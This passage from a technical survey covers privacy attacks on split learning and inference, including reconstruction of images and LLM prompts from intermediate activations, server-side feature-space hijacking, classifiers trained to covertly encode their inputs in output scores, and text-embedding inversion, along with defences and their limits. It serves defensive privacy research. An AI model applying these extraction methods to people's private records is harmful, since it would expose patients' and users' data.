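The attack also worked when the client kept the last layers and the labels to itself. The error stayed below 0.025, and the server inferred over 98% of the labels.

SDAR needs labelled images from the client's own classes. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) removes this requirement, and does without h as well. Its attack, FORA, trains the substitute only to produce activations with the same distribution as the real ones, by minimising

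log(1 − D(f̂(x′))) + ‖mean φ(f̂(x′)) − mean φ(v)‖.

The first term comes from a discriminator, as in SDAR. The second is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the averages of a large collection of functions φ over the two sets of activations. If the averages agree for every function in a rich enough collection, the distributions are the same. The server then trains an inverse network on the substitute and applies it to its stored activations.

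The paper compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, using a network called MobileNet. The scores are SSIM:

| Split point | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In this test, PCAT used 5% of the private images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* says PCAT requires such images and criticises this as unrealistic. Zhu and colleagues ran PCAT without any private images, so it can work without them, though perhaps less well. FORA used 5,000 images from a different collection. When those images showed only animals, its score at the second split point fell from 0.83 to 0.73, so it could still reconstruct vehicles.

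Faces were harder for FORA, which scored 0.48 at the second split point with auxiliary images from another collection of faces, compared with 0.78 with images from the same collection. Chest X-rays are probably more like faces than like mixed photographs, since they all show the same body part from the same angle. Differences between two hospitals' scanners could therefore weaken the attack, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested medical images.

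PCAT, SDAR and FORA all work without queries, and anyone who stores enough activations could run FORA, even without access to any part of the network. In these experiments, the server collected activations from thousands of images during training. A provider that only runs inference would have to wait to collect activations from enough patients, but they would all come from the same fixed encoder, which should make the substitute easier to train.

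### Generative attacks and the pairs they need

An inverse network that minimises squared error tends to produce blurry images, because it averages all the images that fit the activations. The most recent attacks add detail with generative models already trained on images. These attacks produce much sharper reconstructions, but the main ones require queries.

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the encoder's parameters. The attacker searches the inputs of a face generator G, rather than pixels, for a z that makes f(G(z)) close to v. The attacker then adjusts the values inside the generator, one block of layers at a time, and limits how far each value can move so that the result still looks like a face. At the deepest of three split points in an 18-layer network, this method scored an SSIM of 0.70, compared with 0.31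 for the pixel search of He and colleagues.

The version of the attack that relies only on queries was much weaker. At the shallowest split point it scored 0.59, compared with 0.95 when the attacker had the parameters and 0.76 for an ordinary inverse network. Queries seem to be more useful for collecting training pairs than for guiding a search.

In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) train an attack called FIA-Flow on 4,096 image-activation pairs that they obtained by querying the encoder. The attack first translates activations into the compressed code of an existing image generator. A second network, built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, corrects the code so that it resembles that of a natural photograph, and the first generator's decoder turns it into a picture. When the activations came from the last stage of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, a separate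 classification step correctly identified 36.8% of the reconstructed images. With 128 training pairs, the figure was still 27.7%.

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) used 68,410 pairs in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*. Their method predicts the most likely image code and how uncertain each part of it is, draws a code at random from that range, and refines it, using the activations throughout. On the ConvNeXt network, an outside model gave the reconstruction the same label as the original 80.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% for FIA-Flow.

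| Attack | What it needs besides the activations | Query-free? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, substitute encoder | Later layers, similar labelled images | Yes |
| *UnSplit* | The encoder's structure | Yes |
| Gao and Zhang (PCAT) | Later layers, labelled images, possibly some private ones | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues (SDAR) | Later layers, similar labelled images | Yes |
| *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (FORA) | Similar images without labels | Yes |
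| Qiu and colleagues | The encoder's parameters (or queries), a face generator | No |
| Ren and colleagues (FIA-Flow) | 128 to 4,096 pairs, an image generator | No |
| Perera and colleagues | 68,410 pairs, an image generator | No |

Ren and colleagues list similar requirements for other recent attacks: DRAG needs the parameters, DIA needs 40,000 pairs, and DMB needs either the parameters or 4,096 pairs.

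Sharper images are not always more accurate. The activations don't determine every detail, so the generator fills in the rest, and the method of Perera and colleagues produces a different image on each run, even with the same activations. A reconstructed X-ray could show a convincing rib fracture that the patient never had. An attacker could reduce this risk by generating several versions and trusting only what appears in all of them.

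Some of the scores should also be interpreted with care. At the last stage of ResNet-50, an older search method had an SSIM of 0.50 in the tests by Ren and colleagues, well above the 0.3 threshold, yet the classifier identified none of its images. FIA-Flow's SSIM was only slightly higher, at 0.58. The classifier's 36.8% score for FIA-Flow may also be too high, because the classifier was a ResNet-50 and may respond to the same features as the network under attack. When a language model compared descriptions of the originals and the reconstructions, it found the same main object in only 18% of cases.

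### Where a provider could get pairs

Ren and colleagues used queries to test FIA-Flow, but they picked the images at random, so the attack doesn't depend on carefully chosen queries. Pairs of images and intermediate outputs that a provider obtained another way should also work, as long as the images resemble the secret ones.

Pairs are easiest to get when the hospital has split a published model without retraining it. The provider can identify the model by comparing the weights of h with those of public downloads. The matching download also contains f, which the provider can run to generate unlimited pairs.

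A service open to the public is nearly as easy to exploit. One of the provider's employees can sign up and submit photographs, so the provider doesn't need to collude with another customer.

A hospital that trains its own encoder and keeps it on its own machines avoids both problems, but could still leak pairs by accident. Its engineers might test a new installation by sending a few hundred public X-rays through it. The provider would see a burst of activations before the first patient's scan, and could use its own predictions to work out which public image produced each one. Even a hundred or so pairs could be enough, since FIA-Flow got useful results from 128. Engineers can avoid this leak by testing with images they never publish, or by replacing the encoder and retraining the network after the test.

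### Whether a deeper split protects the image

Keeping more layers on the device weakens every attack, but no particular number of layers is safe. He et al. could not reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from the sixth convolutional layer even with the parameters, and FORA failed at its fourth split point, but SDAR recovered images after 15 layers.

The amount of data that leaves the device may be a better guide than depth. The figures below are for FIA-Flow on ResNet-50. The second column, derived from the network's standard design, shows how many numbers the device sends per image pixel. For comparison, a colour image has three numbers per pixel.

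| Split after stage | Numbers sent per pixel | PSNR | Images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 30.0 | 71.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 29.7 | 71.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 26.3 | 69.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 20.3 | 36.8% |

The reconstructions stayed good until the device sent fewer numbers than the image contains. In the hardest of the main SDAR tests, the device still sent four numbers per pixel. Zhu and colleagues also found that wider networks, which send more numbers at the same depth, are easier to attack. A greyscale X-ray has only one number per pixel, so even the output of ResNet-50's last stage would contain twice as many numbers as the image.

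This count is only a rough guide, because trained layers can discard information without making their output smaller, and the numbers can vary in precision. Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's activations heavily, which reduced the network's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. After they retrained their attack on the compressed activations, a standard score for how well another model could find objects in the reconstructions was 37.7%, down from 65.9% without compression.

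He and colleagues recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device. Such a layer mixes information from the whole image and usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. In their tests on MNIST, query-free reconstructions from the outputs of such a layer were much worse. The method of Perera and colleagues would not apply to these outputs, because it assumes that each position in the activations describes the matching part of the image. But neither point shows that the layer would stop an attacker who has pairs of inputs and activations and a method designed for such layers.

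The advice also suits older networks better than newer ones. The MNIST classifier had three fully connected layers, so the device could keep one and leave two to the provider. ResNet-20 has only one, which produces the final answer, so a hospital that kept it on the device would be running the whole network itself.

Even a less extreme split puts a heavy computing load on the device. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning*, prefer shallow splits because the device usually has little computing power. In ResNet-20, moving from 9 layers on the device to 15 raises its share of the parameters from 11% to 46%, and the SDAR attack still worked with 15 layers on the device.

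## Providers that supply or steer the owner's encoder

A ban on queries achieves little against a provider that wrote the encoder. The ban is meant to keep the provider from finding out what the encoder does, but this provider already knows and can run its own copy on any input. The ban also achieves little against a provider that can steer the encoder's training or train it in advance to leak.

Large language models are the usual example of a supplied encoder. Few hospitals could train one, and the first layers have to match the later ones, so the company that runs the later layers normally supplies the first layers too. When the company receives the activations of the chest-pain patient's note, it has the exact parameters that produced them.

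### Recovering a prompt with ActInv

An attacker who knows the parameters can recover an image by adjusting its pixels until the activations match. This doesn't work directly for text, because there is no token halfway between "chest" and "heart". ActInv, an attack by Fan, Wang and colleagues, instead searches over the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Let E be the model's embedding table, with one vector e_w for each token w, and let g be the layers on the client's device after the table lookup.

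1. The server picks L vectors at random from E, one for each row of activations it received.
2. It runs them through g and compares the result with the real activations v.
3. It adjusts the vectors by gradient descent for 2,000 steps to find ĥ = argminₕ Dist(g(h), v), where Dist is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors).
4. It replaces each vector with the nearest token in the table: x̂ⱼ = argmin_w Dist(ĥⱼ, e_w).

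They scored the results in three ways. *Precision* is the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct, and *recall* is the share of original tokens that the attack recovered. Neither depends on word order, but *ROUGE-L* does because it uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts. If the note reads "patient has chest pain today" and the attack returns "chest pain today patient has", precision and recall are both 100%, but ROUGE-L is 60%.

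The figures below are for the dialogues between patients and doctors, with five blocks of the model on the client's device.

| Model | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 99.8% | 98.5% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.99 |
| Falcon3, 1 billion | 96.8% | 92.1% | 0.91 |
| Falcon3, 10 billion | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.99 |

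The evaluation has no baseline that guesses from general knowledge alone, but nobody could guess 99% of a patient's words that way. On a set of general questions, the attack on the 8-billion-parameter model took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. Adding random noise did not protect the prompts much. On the smallest Qwen3 model, noise with a variance of 0.1 left the attack's precision at 97%, while a variance of 1 cut it to 4% but also ruined the model's answers.

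### Trying one token at a time

The server can also recover the prompt without gradient descent. In a decoder-only language model, the design behind most current chatbots, each row of activations depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the first row depends only on the first token. The server can run every token in the vocabulary through its copy of the client's layers and find the one that produces that row. It then keeps that token fixed, tries every possible second token, and continues this way to the end of the prompt.

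This makes the search much smaller. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000¹¹² possible prompts of 112 tokens, but the server needs at most 128,000 × 112 trials, or about 14 million. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) reduced the number further by having a language model suggest likely next tokens. They usually found the right token within about 100 trials, so recovering a 50-token prompt took around two minutes.

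The method depends on different prompts producing different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that decoder-only models almost surely have this property, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero. It also presents a similar token-by-token attack, SipIt. The proof doesn't guarantee a working attack, because two rows could differ by less than the rounding errors that vary between graphics processors. Thomas and colleagues therefore accepted a token when its row was close enough to the real one. On 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, they recovered at least 99.7% perfectly at every layer they tested.

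### What depth hides

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested how far into a model the prompt remains recoverable. They used gradient descent, which becomes unstable in deep models because each layer can magnify the gradient. When they adjusted the token vectors directly, the gradients at layer 8 reached a magnitude of about 10¹². Their remedy, Token Basis Selection, builds each token vector as a weighted mix of fixed directions from the embedding table and limits how large the mix can get.

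The table shows the results on Llama-2, which has 32 layers, for prompts of up to 63 tokens. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. The first row comes from adjusting the vectors directly and the others from Token Basis Selection.

| Layer | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

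At layer 26, the token-by-token search recovered 99.7% of prompts perfectly on a newer Llama model and 100% on Gemma-2, for which layer 26 is the last. The words were still in the activations, so the earlier figures, which make depth look like a partial defence, reflect the trouble gradient descent had in finding them. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, likewise conclude that the last-layer activations of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, are as sensitive as the input text.

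This is unsurprising given the size of the activations. Identifying one of 128,000 tokens takes 17 bits, and Llama-3 sends 4,096 numbers for each token at every depth.

Long prompts are also vulnerable. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3 with an F1 of 86.9. Many of the errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", which would rarely stop a reader from understanding the patient's problem.

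### Shuffled activations

Some designers have tried to hide the activations by shuffling them. *PermLLM* (2024) randomly shuffles the numbers within each row separately, then shuffles the rows. A row of 4,096 numbers has 4,096! possible orders, far too many to find the right one by guessing.

Thomas and colleagues sorted the numbers in each candidate row and each received row before comparing them, so they did not need to guess the order of the shuffled numbers. For example, shuffling (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) may give (0.8, 0.3, −1.2), but sorting either list gives (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). They looked for a match among all the rows that remained, and recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of prompts perfectly.

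*PermLLM* considers an attacker that matches sets of numbers, but assumes the attacker would need exponential computing power. The token-by-token search refutes that estimate. However, the scheme is also protected by revealing the shuffled values to the user and not to the model's provider. A user learns nothing from recovering their own prompt, so the attack matters only if another party receives the values.

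Two other schemes, STIP and Centaur, expose shuffled activations to outside parties. They keep the embedding table from the server, which should prevent it from testing candidate tokens. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models reuse this table, transposed, as their final layer, which the server holds in shuffled form. If a model doesn't reuse the table, the server can build its own vocabulary by collecting the vectors that arrive with users' requests.

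The designers of these schemes had relied on a theorem about *distance correlation*, a measure of statistical dependence. The theorem implies that, on average, shuffled activations are no more strongly correlated with the input than a single number computed from the input would be. But a single number can identify a word if each word produces a different number. In *Hidden No More*, the same researchers (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) propose dividing the token positions among several servers instead.

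### Steering the encoder with gradients

A hospital that trains its own encoder in split learning keeps the parameters secret, but it updates them using gradients from the server. The hospital cannot see which loss the server used to compute those gradients. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, showed that a malicious server can therefore choose a loss that makes the encoder easy to invert. They call this the *feature-space hijacking attack*.

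The server needs unlabelled records x′ of the same general kind as the secret ones. It does not need to know the encoder's structure or even what the model is for. It trains three networks:

- a pilot encoder f̂ and a decoder r, which together learn to compress and restore the server's own records by minimising ‖r(f̂(x′)) − x′‖²;
- a discriminator D, which learns to give the pilot's outputs a high probability and the hospital's activations a low one.

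The server then discards the real task and sends the hospital the gradient of

log(1 − D(f(x))).

This loss falls as D misclassifies the hospital's activations as the pilot's. Each update moves the hospital's encoder f closer to f̂, until the server can reconstruct the records by applying r to the activations. The passive attack SDAR also uses a discriminator, but it trains the attacker's copy to resemble the hospital's encoder instead.

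In principle, the two sets of activations could overlap while individual records were misplaced, with sevens where the pilot puts ones, but there was little of this in the experiments. Pasquini and colleagues accurately reconstructed handwritten digits and clothing within about 1,000 training steps, and handwritten characters from many alphabets and celebrity faces within 2,000 to 3,000. Moving more layers to the client's side slowed the attack but barely affected the final error.

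The server's own data did not have to match the owner's closely. A face collection with a much wider range of ages and ethnicities worked almost as well as one from the same source, and the attack gave consistent results between two dermatology image collections. The server could reconstruct a digit even when it had no examples of it, though zero was the hardest. A variant that replaces the decoder with a classifier inferred whether a face was a man's or a woman's with over 90% accuracy, and needed fewer steps than the original attack.

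### Detecting a hijack

The hospital cannot expose the attack by asking how accurate the model is, because the server can separately train an honest model on the same activations and report that model's accuracy. The hospital also cannot rely on training its own small classifier to check that the activations are still useful, because hijacked activations have to contain a great deal of information about the records, including what a classifier needs.

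Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *SplitGuard*, proposed a test based on the labels. The hijacker's loss does not depend on them, while an honest server's does. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels, which should produce an unusual gradient if the server is honest. It collects these fake-batch gradients in a set F, and divides the ordinary ones, R, at random into R₁ and R₂. It then computes

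S = [θ(F, R) d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε],

where θ is the angle between the summed gradients of two sets, d is the difference between their average lengths, and ε prevents division by zero. Under an honest server, F differs from R more than R₁ differs from R₂, so S is high. Under a hijacker, all the sets are random samples of the same thing. The client discards the updates from fake batches, and accuracy did not noticeably suffer.

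The client still has to decide when to raise the alarm. The "fast" rule in the table raises it after a single low score, and the "voting" rule waits until most of several groups of scores point to an attack. Both rules caught the attack in all 100 hijacked runs on each dataset. The table gives detection times as shares of the first pass through the training data.

| Dataset | Fast: false alarms | Fast: time to detection | Voting: false alarms | Voting: time to detection |
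|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

Under the fast rule, the attacker had recovered little more than noise when it was detected. But on CIFAR-100 the rule also flagged nine out of ten honest servers, because a model that has learned little reacts weakly to wrong labels. A hospital with a difficult task would have to wait longer before judging the server, while the attacker's images improved.

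The test also detected a server that mixed the hijacking loss with the real one, but it fails against SplitSpy, a later attack described in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). In SplitSpy, the server trains an honest model alongside the attack, uses it to identify the samples with false labels, and returns convincing gradients for them. The survey also covers two defences that need no fake batches. Gradients Scrutinizer checks for statistical properties of honest gradients, and *SplitOut* (2023) flags outliers among the returned gradients.

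Clients can also clip and add noise to the gradients they receive, as in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning* (2022). Erdoğan and colleagues note that this only delays the attack, though a delay would give a detector more time.

### Classifiers whose answers carry the input

A hospital could avoid sending activations by running the provider's whole model on its own machines and returning only the final scores, one for each possible diagnosis. *Vicious Classifiers* (Malekzadeh and Gündüz, 2024) showed that even these scores can encode the input.

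Suppose an honest model gives an X-ray a score of 7 for pneumonia and 2 for healthy. A dishonest one could return 7.63 and 2.04, using the decimals for the patient's age, 63, and number of earlier admissions, 4. The diagnosis is the same, so the hospital has no reason for suspicion. Neural networks can learn much subtler codes. The provider trains the classifier F together with a secret decoder, minimising

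β_C × (classification error) + β_R × (reconstruction error),

where the two weights β set the balance. It gives F to the hospital and keeps the decoder. The attack would work equally well if the hospital encrypted the whole computation, because the provider needs only the output.

These results use equal weights. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and CelebA contains faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

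| Dataset | Scores sent | Honest accuracy | Vicious accuracy | PSNR | SSIM | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 22.1 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.9% | 91.3% | 15.4 | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 68.1% | 67.5% | 16.8 | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 47.0% | 46.0% | 16.8 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| CelebA | 40 | 88.4% | 88.0% | 19.1 | 0.81 | 1.24 |

The last column is a measure that Malekzadeh and Gündüz devised. It divides each record's distance from the average record by its distance from the reconstruction, using a distance that allows for correlations between pixels. The baseline score is 1, which an attacker would get by always submitting the average record. By this measure, the attack worked well on digits and faces but revealed almost nothing about CIFAR-10 photographs. The PSNR of the CIFAR-10 reconstructions is about 3 decibels better than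 a grey square's, so the decoder probably recovered broad patches of colour and little detail.

A provider willing to lose accuracy can reconstruct images more faithfully. On TinyImageNet, tripling the weight on reconstruction raised the SSIM to 0.69 and lowered accuracy to 42.7%. A hospital might not notice the lower accuracy if it had no honestly trained model for comparison.

### What the data owner can check

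If the provider supplied the encoder, the hospital cannot detect the provider's attack, because it runs on the provider's own machines. The hospital also has the encoder, so it can run the same attack first and see how much of its notes the attack recovers.

The hospital can also retrain its layers in private, so that the provider's copy no longer matches. Dong and colleagues tested something close to this. When the attacker had the exact weights, one version of their attack scored an F1 of about 91 on mental health prompts. When the attacker had the original Llama-3 and the target was a version that someone else had retrained on medical text, the score fell to 32. Queries let the attacker adjust its copy, which raised the score to 43. A separate inverse model, trained on queried pairs, reached 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language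 Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports more than 50% accuracy in most cases for an attacker with few queries and no auxiliary data. Private retraining therefore makes the ban on queries useful again, if the hospital can enforce it.

In split learning, the hospital can monitor the gradients and stop at the first alarm, but it cannot take back the activations it has already sent. Training the encoder without the server and then freezing it would be safer, because the server's gradients would no longer change the encoder. The server could still try the passive attacks.

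Malekzadeh and Gündüz suggest testing whether a supplied classifier is close to the best solution for its stated task, since a model trained for a second purpose probably isn't. The test requires a small labelled dataset, several rounds of training and a threshold for suspicion. A badly trained model with no hidden purpose might also fail it. A simpler defence is to send the provider only the name of the most likely class. With ten classes, this reveals at most 3.3 bits, far too little to encode an image. A provider that needs the scores to judge the model's confidence would object.

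The honest-but-curious model misses much of this danger. At inference, the provider of a vicious classifier follows the protocol exactly, having done the damage during training. In the guessing game, the challenger fixes the encoder f before the attacker does anything. For a provider that controls the software, the attacker should choose f, subject only to the model being accurate enough to avoid suspicion:

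S = max over f with accuracy ≥ a of E[s(x, A(f(x), K))].

This maximum is at least as high as the success rate against any honestly trained encoder of the same accuracy. Tests on honest encoders can therefore make a pipeline look safer than it is, and nearly all tests of passive attacks use honest encoders. Even a careful audit covers only the version the hospital examined. If the provider can update the client's software remotely, it can replace the encoder after the audit, so the hospital needs to control updates and repeat its checks on each new version.

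## Text embeddings held without the model that made them

The host of a vector database, or a thief who copies its storage, has less information than the server of a split language model. Either attacker has one embedding for each of the hospital's notes instead of a vector for every token, and usually has no part of the model.

### What queries make possible

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a text an attacker can recover from its embedding with query access to the embedding model. The attack, vec2text, first queries the model to embed 5 million public passages and trains a language model to write out a passage from its embedding. On passages of 32 tokens, this language model's guesses were almost never exactly right. The attack then queries the embedding model again to embed each guess, compares the result with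 the target embedding, and revises the text, up to 50 times. With several candidates kept at each round, it recovered 92% of the passages exactly.

Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names in 32-token extracts from clinical notes, where invented names had replaced the deleted ones, and it reproduced 26% of the extracts exactly. With an OpenAI model, exact recovery fell from 61% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8% for texts of about 81 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and got 94% where the original result was 92%, but only 4.8% where the original was 61%.

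Elaasar and Lopes ran the attack on newer commercial models, with at most five revisions. It recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. These prompts were not patient notes, and many may have been easy to recover because they follow a common pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of".

A query-free attacker can't make training pairs or check its guesses. But a hospital that uses a commercial encoder may not be able to keep the encoder's identity secret. The number of dimensions in the vectors already rules out many models. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified hidden models without seeing any vectors. They sent a search system odd queries, such as strings of random letters, and compared the documents it returned with those that each candidate model would return. Their attack requires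 search access, knowledge of the system's documents, and a list of candidates that includes the right model. An attacker who has identified the model can usually buy query access to it. The attacks below therefore matter most when the hospital has trained its own encoder or altered the embeddings with a secret key.

### A few thousand leaked pairs

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, assume that a breach has exposed a few thousand texts together with their embeddings. The attacker uses these pairs to build a substitute encoder:

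1. It takes a public embedding model and adds a small linear layer, the adapter.
2. It trains the adapter on the leaked texts to minimise MSE(E, Ê) + ‖Q − Q̂‖² / N². Here E and Ê hold the real and substitute embeddings of N texts, and Q and Q̂ hold the similarities between every two texts in each set.
3. It runs other text through the substitute to produce more pairs.
4. It trains a decoder on the leaked and new pairs, while a discriminator pushes the substitute's embeddings to look like real ones.

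The extra pairs helped, but the reconstructions of general text remained poor. With 8,000 leaked pairs made from Wikipedia sentences and an OpenAI encoder, a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone reached a ROUGE-L of 0.14, and adding the extra pairs raised it to 0.22. The attacker did not need to know which encoder the owner used, because changing the public model in step 1 changed the result by less than two percentage points.

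The results on the first sentences of intensive care notes were far better. In this test the attacker had 4,000 leaked pairs, and its other text was casual conversation. The table shows how often each attack recovered the details in a sentence.

| Detail | Leaked pairs only | With the substitute encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.8% | 98.8% |
| Sex | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Disease | 19.4% | 79.1% |
| Symptom | 22.2% | 79.5% |
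| Medical history | 17.5% | 65.4% |

These figures need confirmation, because the errors in the published examples are strange. In one, the attack reproduced a heart measurement and several abbreviations exactly but wrote "past" for "history". In another, it wrote "woman" for "female". Inversion attacks usually make the opposite mistake. For example, vec2text got the ordinary words of a clinical note roughly right but garbled the surname. Huang and colleagues added altered copies of leaked sentences to the training data. If altered copies of some test sentences had also been added, they would explain both the odd synonyms and the high scores. There may be another explanation, but the result on general text is the safer guide for now.

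### Translating from an unknown model to a known one

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also removes the need for leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The attacker has a set of embeddings from an unknown encoder M₁, knows that they represent English text, and can use some other encoder M₂. The paper's method, vec2vec, translates the unknown embeddings into the space of M₂, where the attacker can use tools that require querying the encoder.

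This is possible because similarity depends mostly on the texts. A note about chest pain should be closer to one about angina than to one about a broken wrist, whichever model computes the embeddings. Two models therefore produce clouds of points with roughly the same shape, even though the individual numbers are unrelated. Jha and colleagues conjecture that models trained for the same purpose converge on one underlying structure, and that an attacker can learn it without matched examples.

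Vec2vec passes each embedding u through an input adapter A₁ for the unknown model, a shared network T, and an output adapter B₂ for the known one:

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))).

A second set of adapters translates in the other direction, F₂. The output of T is the shared latent space, in which the same text should get nearly the same vector whichever model it came from. Four losses train the system:

- *Adversarial loss.* The translator learns to fool discriminators that compare translated embeddings with real ones, and latent vectors from one model with those from the other.
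- *Reconstruction loss.* Passing u into the latent space and back to its own model should return u, so B₁(T(A₁(u))) ≈ u.
- *Cycle-consistency loss.* Translating u to the other model and back should also return u, so F₂(F₁(u)) ≈ u.
- *Vector space preservation.* Two embeddings should be as similar after translation as before.

As in feature-space hijacking, the adversarial loss alone could match the two sets of embeddings overall while misplacing individual texts. The other losses make this less likely. In one test, removing either of the last two cut the share of correct matches from 91% to about zero.

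Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million Wikipedia passages for each model, with no passage in common. To test it, they translated the embeddings of new texts and checked whether the real M₂ embedding nearest each translation belonged to the same text. There were 8,192 candidates for the Wikipedia passages and patient records, and 800 for the tweets. Some of the results are below. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is for Wikipedia.

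| From → to | Cosine similarity | Wikipedia, untranslated | Wikipedia | Tweets | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.80 | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Stella → GTR | 0.82 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GTR → GTE | 0.87 | 0% | 93% | 96% | 12% |
| GTR → E5 | 0.83 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| Stella → GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is an easy case because Stella and GTE both started from the language model BERT, and their embeddings match without any translation. The other rows are harder, and their results on Wikipedia are strong for an attacker with no pairs.

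Cosine similarity is a poor measure of how well the translation worked. For GTR → E5, a standard matching method also reached a cosine similarity of 0.83 but got no matches right. Embeddings from the same model share a large common component, so even a wrong embedding can point in nearly the right direction.

On patient records, matching accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 1% to 60%. Even these tests favored the attacker, because the translator had trained on Wikipedia embeddings from both encoders. A thief with a hospital's database would have only embeddings of the hospital's notes from one encoder, and would have to find similar text to embed with the other.

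### The same attack with linear maps

Training vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU and often fails. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% correct matches within a fixed amount of training. An attacker without matched pairs of embeddings can't measure this accuracy and would have to use the training losses to judge which run had worked.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural networks with something close to a rotation. The method first sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matches the clusters by their similarities to each other. Suppose there are only three clusters on each side:

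| Unknown model | Similarity | Known model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters 1 and 2 | 0.6 | Heart and lungs | 0.6 |
| Clusters 1 and 3 | 0.1 | Heart and billing | 0.1 |
| Clusters 2 and 3 | 0.3 | Lungs and billing | 0.3 |

Cluster 1 must be the heart notes, because it belongs to both the most similar and the least similar pair. Cluster 2 is then the lung notes, and cluster 3 is billing. With 20 clusters, the similarities never agree exactly, so the method searches for the matching π that maximises

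Σᵢⱼ Sᴬᵢⱼ Sᴮ_π(i)π(j),

where Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the two tables of similarities. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times, because any single attempt may go wrong.

The matched clusters serve as landmarks. The method describes each embedding by its similarity to every landmark and pairs it with the average of the 50 embeddings in the other set that have the most similar descriptions. It then solves the Procrustes problem for these approximate pairs, as one would for a secret rotation of numerical records. It applies the resulting rotation, finds better pairs, and solves the problem again, repeating these steps many times.

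Using about 26,000 embeddings from each model, the method correctly matched 96% to 100% of texts for every pair among the five models, in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Dar drew both sets of texts from one Wikipedia-based collection and did not try to recover any text from the results.

### What the attacker still needs

| Attack | Leaked pairs | Embeddings from the unknown encoder, without their texts | Other requirements |
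|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4,000 to 8,000 in the main tests | The targets | A public encoder, other text |
| Jha and colleagues (vec2vec) | None | 50,000 to 1 million | A known encoder, similar text |
| Dar (mini-vec2vec) | None | About 26,000 | A known encoder, text from the same collection |

Vec2vec's accuracy depends heavily on the number of embeddings from the unknown model. In one test with a million embeddings from the known model, it got 81% of matches right with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model, but only 1% with 10,000. A small clinic may have too few notes for the attack to work, though Dar's method suggests that future attacks will need fewer embeddings.

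The attacker's reference text also has to cover similar subjects to the stolen text, in similar proportions. If a tenth of the hospital's notes concern dialysis and the reference text never mentions it, the dialysis cluster has no counterpart, and the attack may match it to something else. None of these experiments trained on private notes paired with ordinary public text, which is what most attackers would have to do.

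The two encoders also have to be comparable. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings well between GTE and a much larger model, Qwen, with 88% to 92% correct matches among 1,024 candidates. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and captions, correct matches ranged from 0% to 72%.

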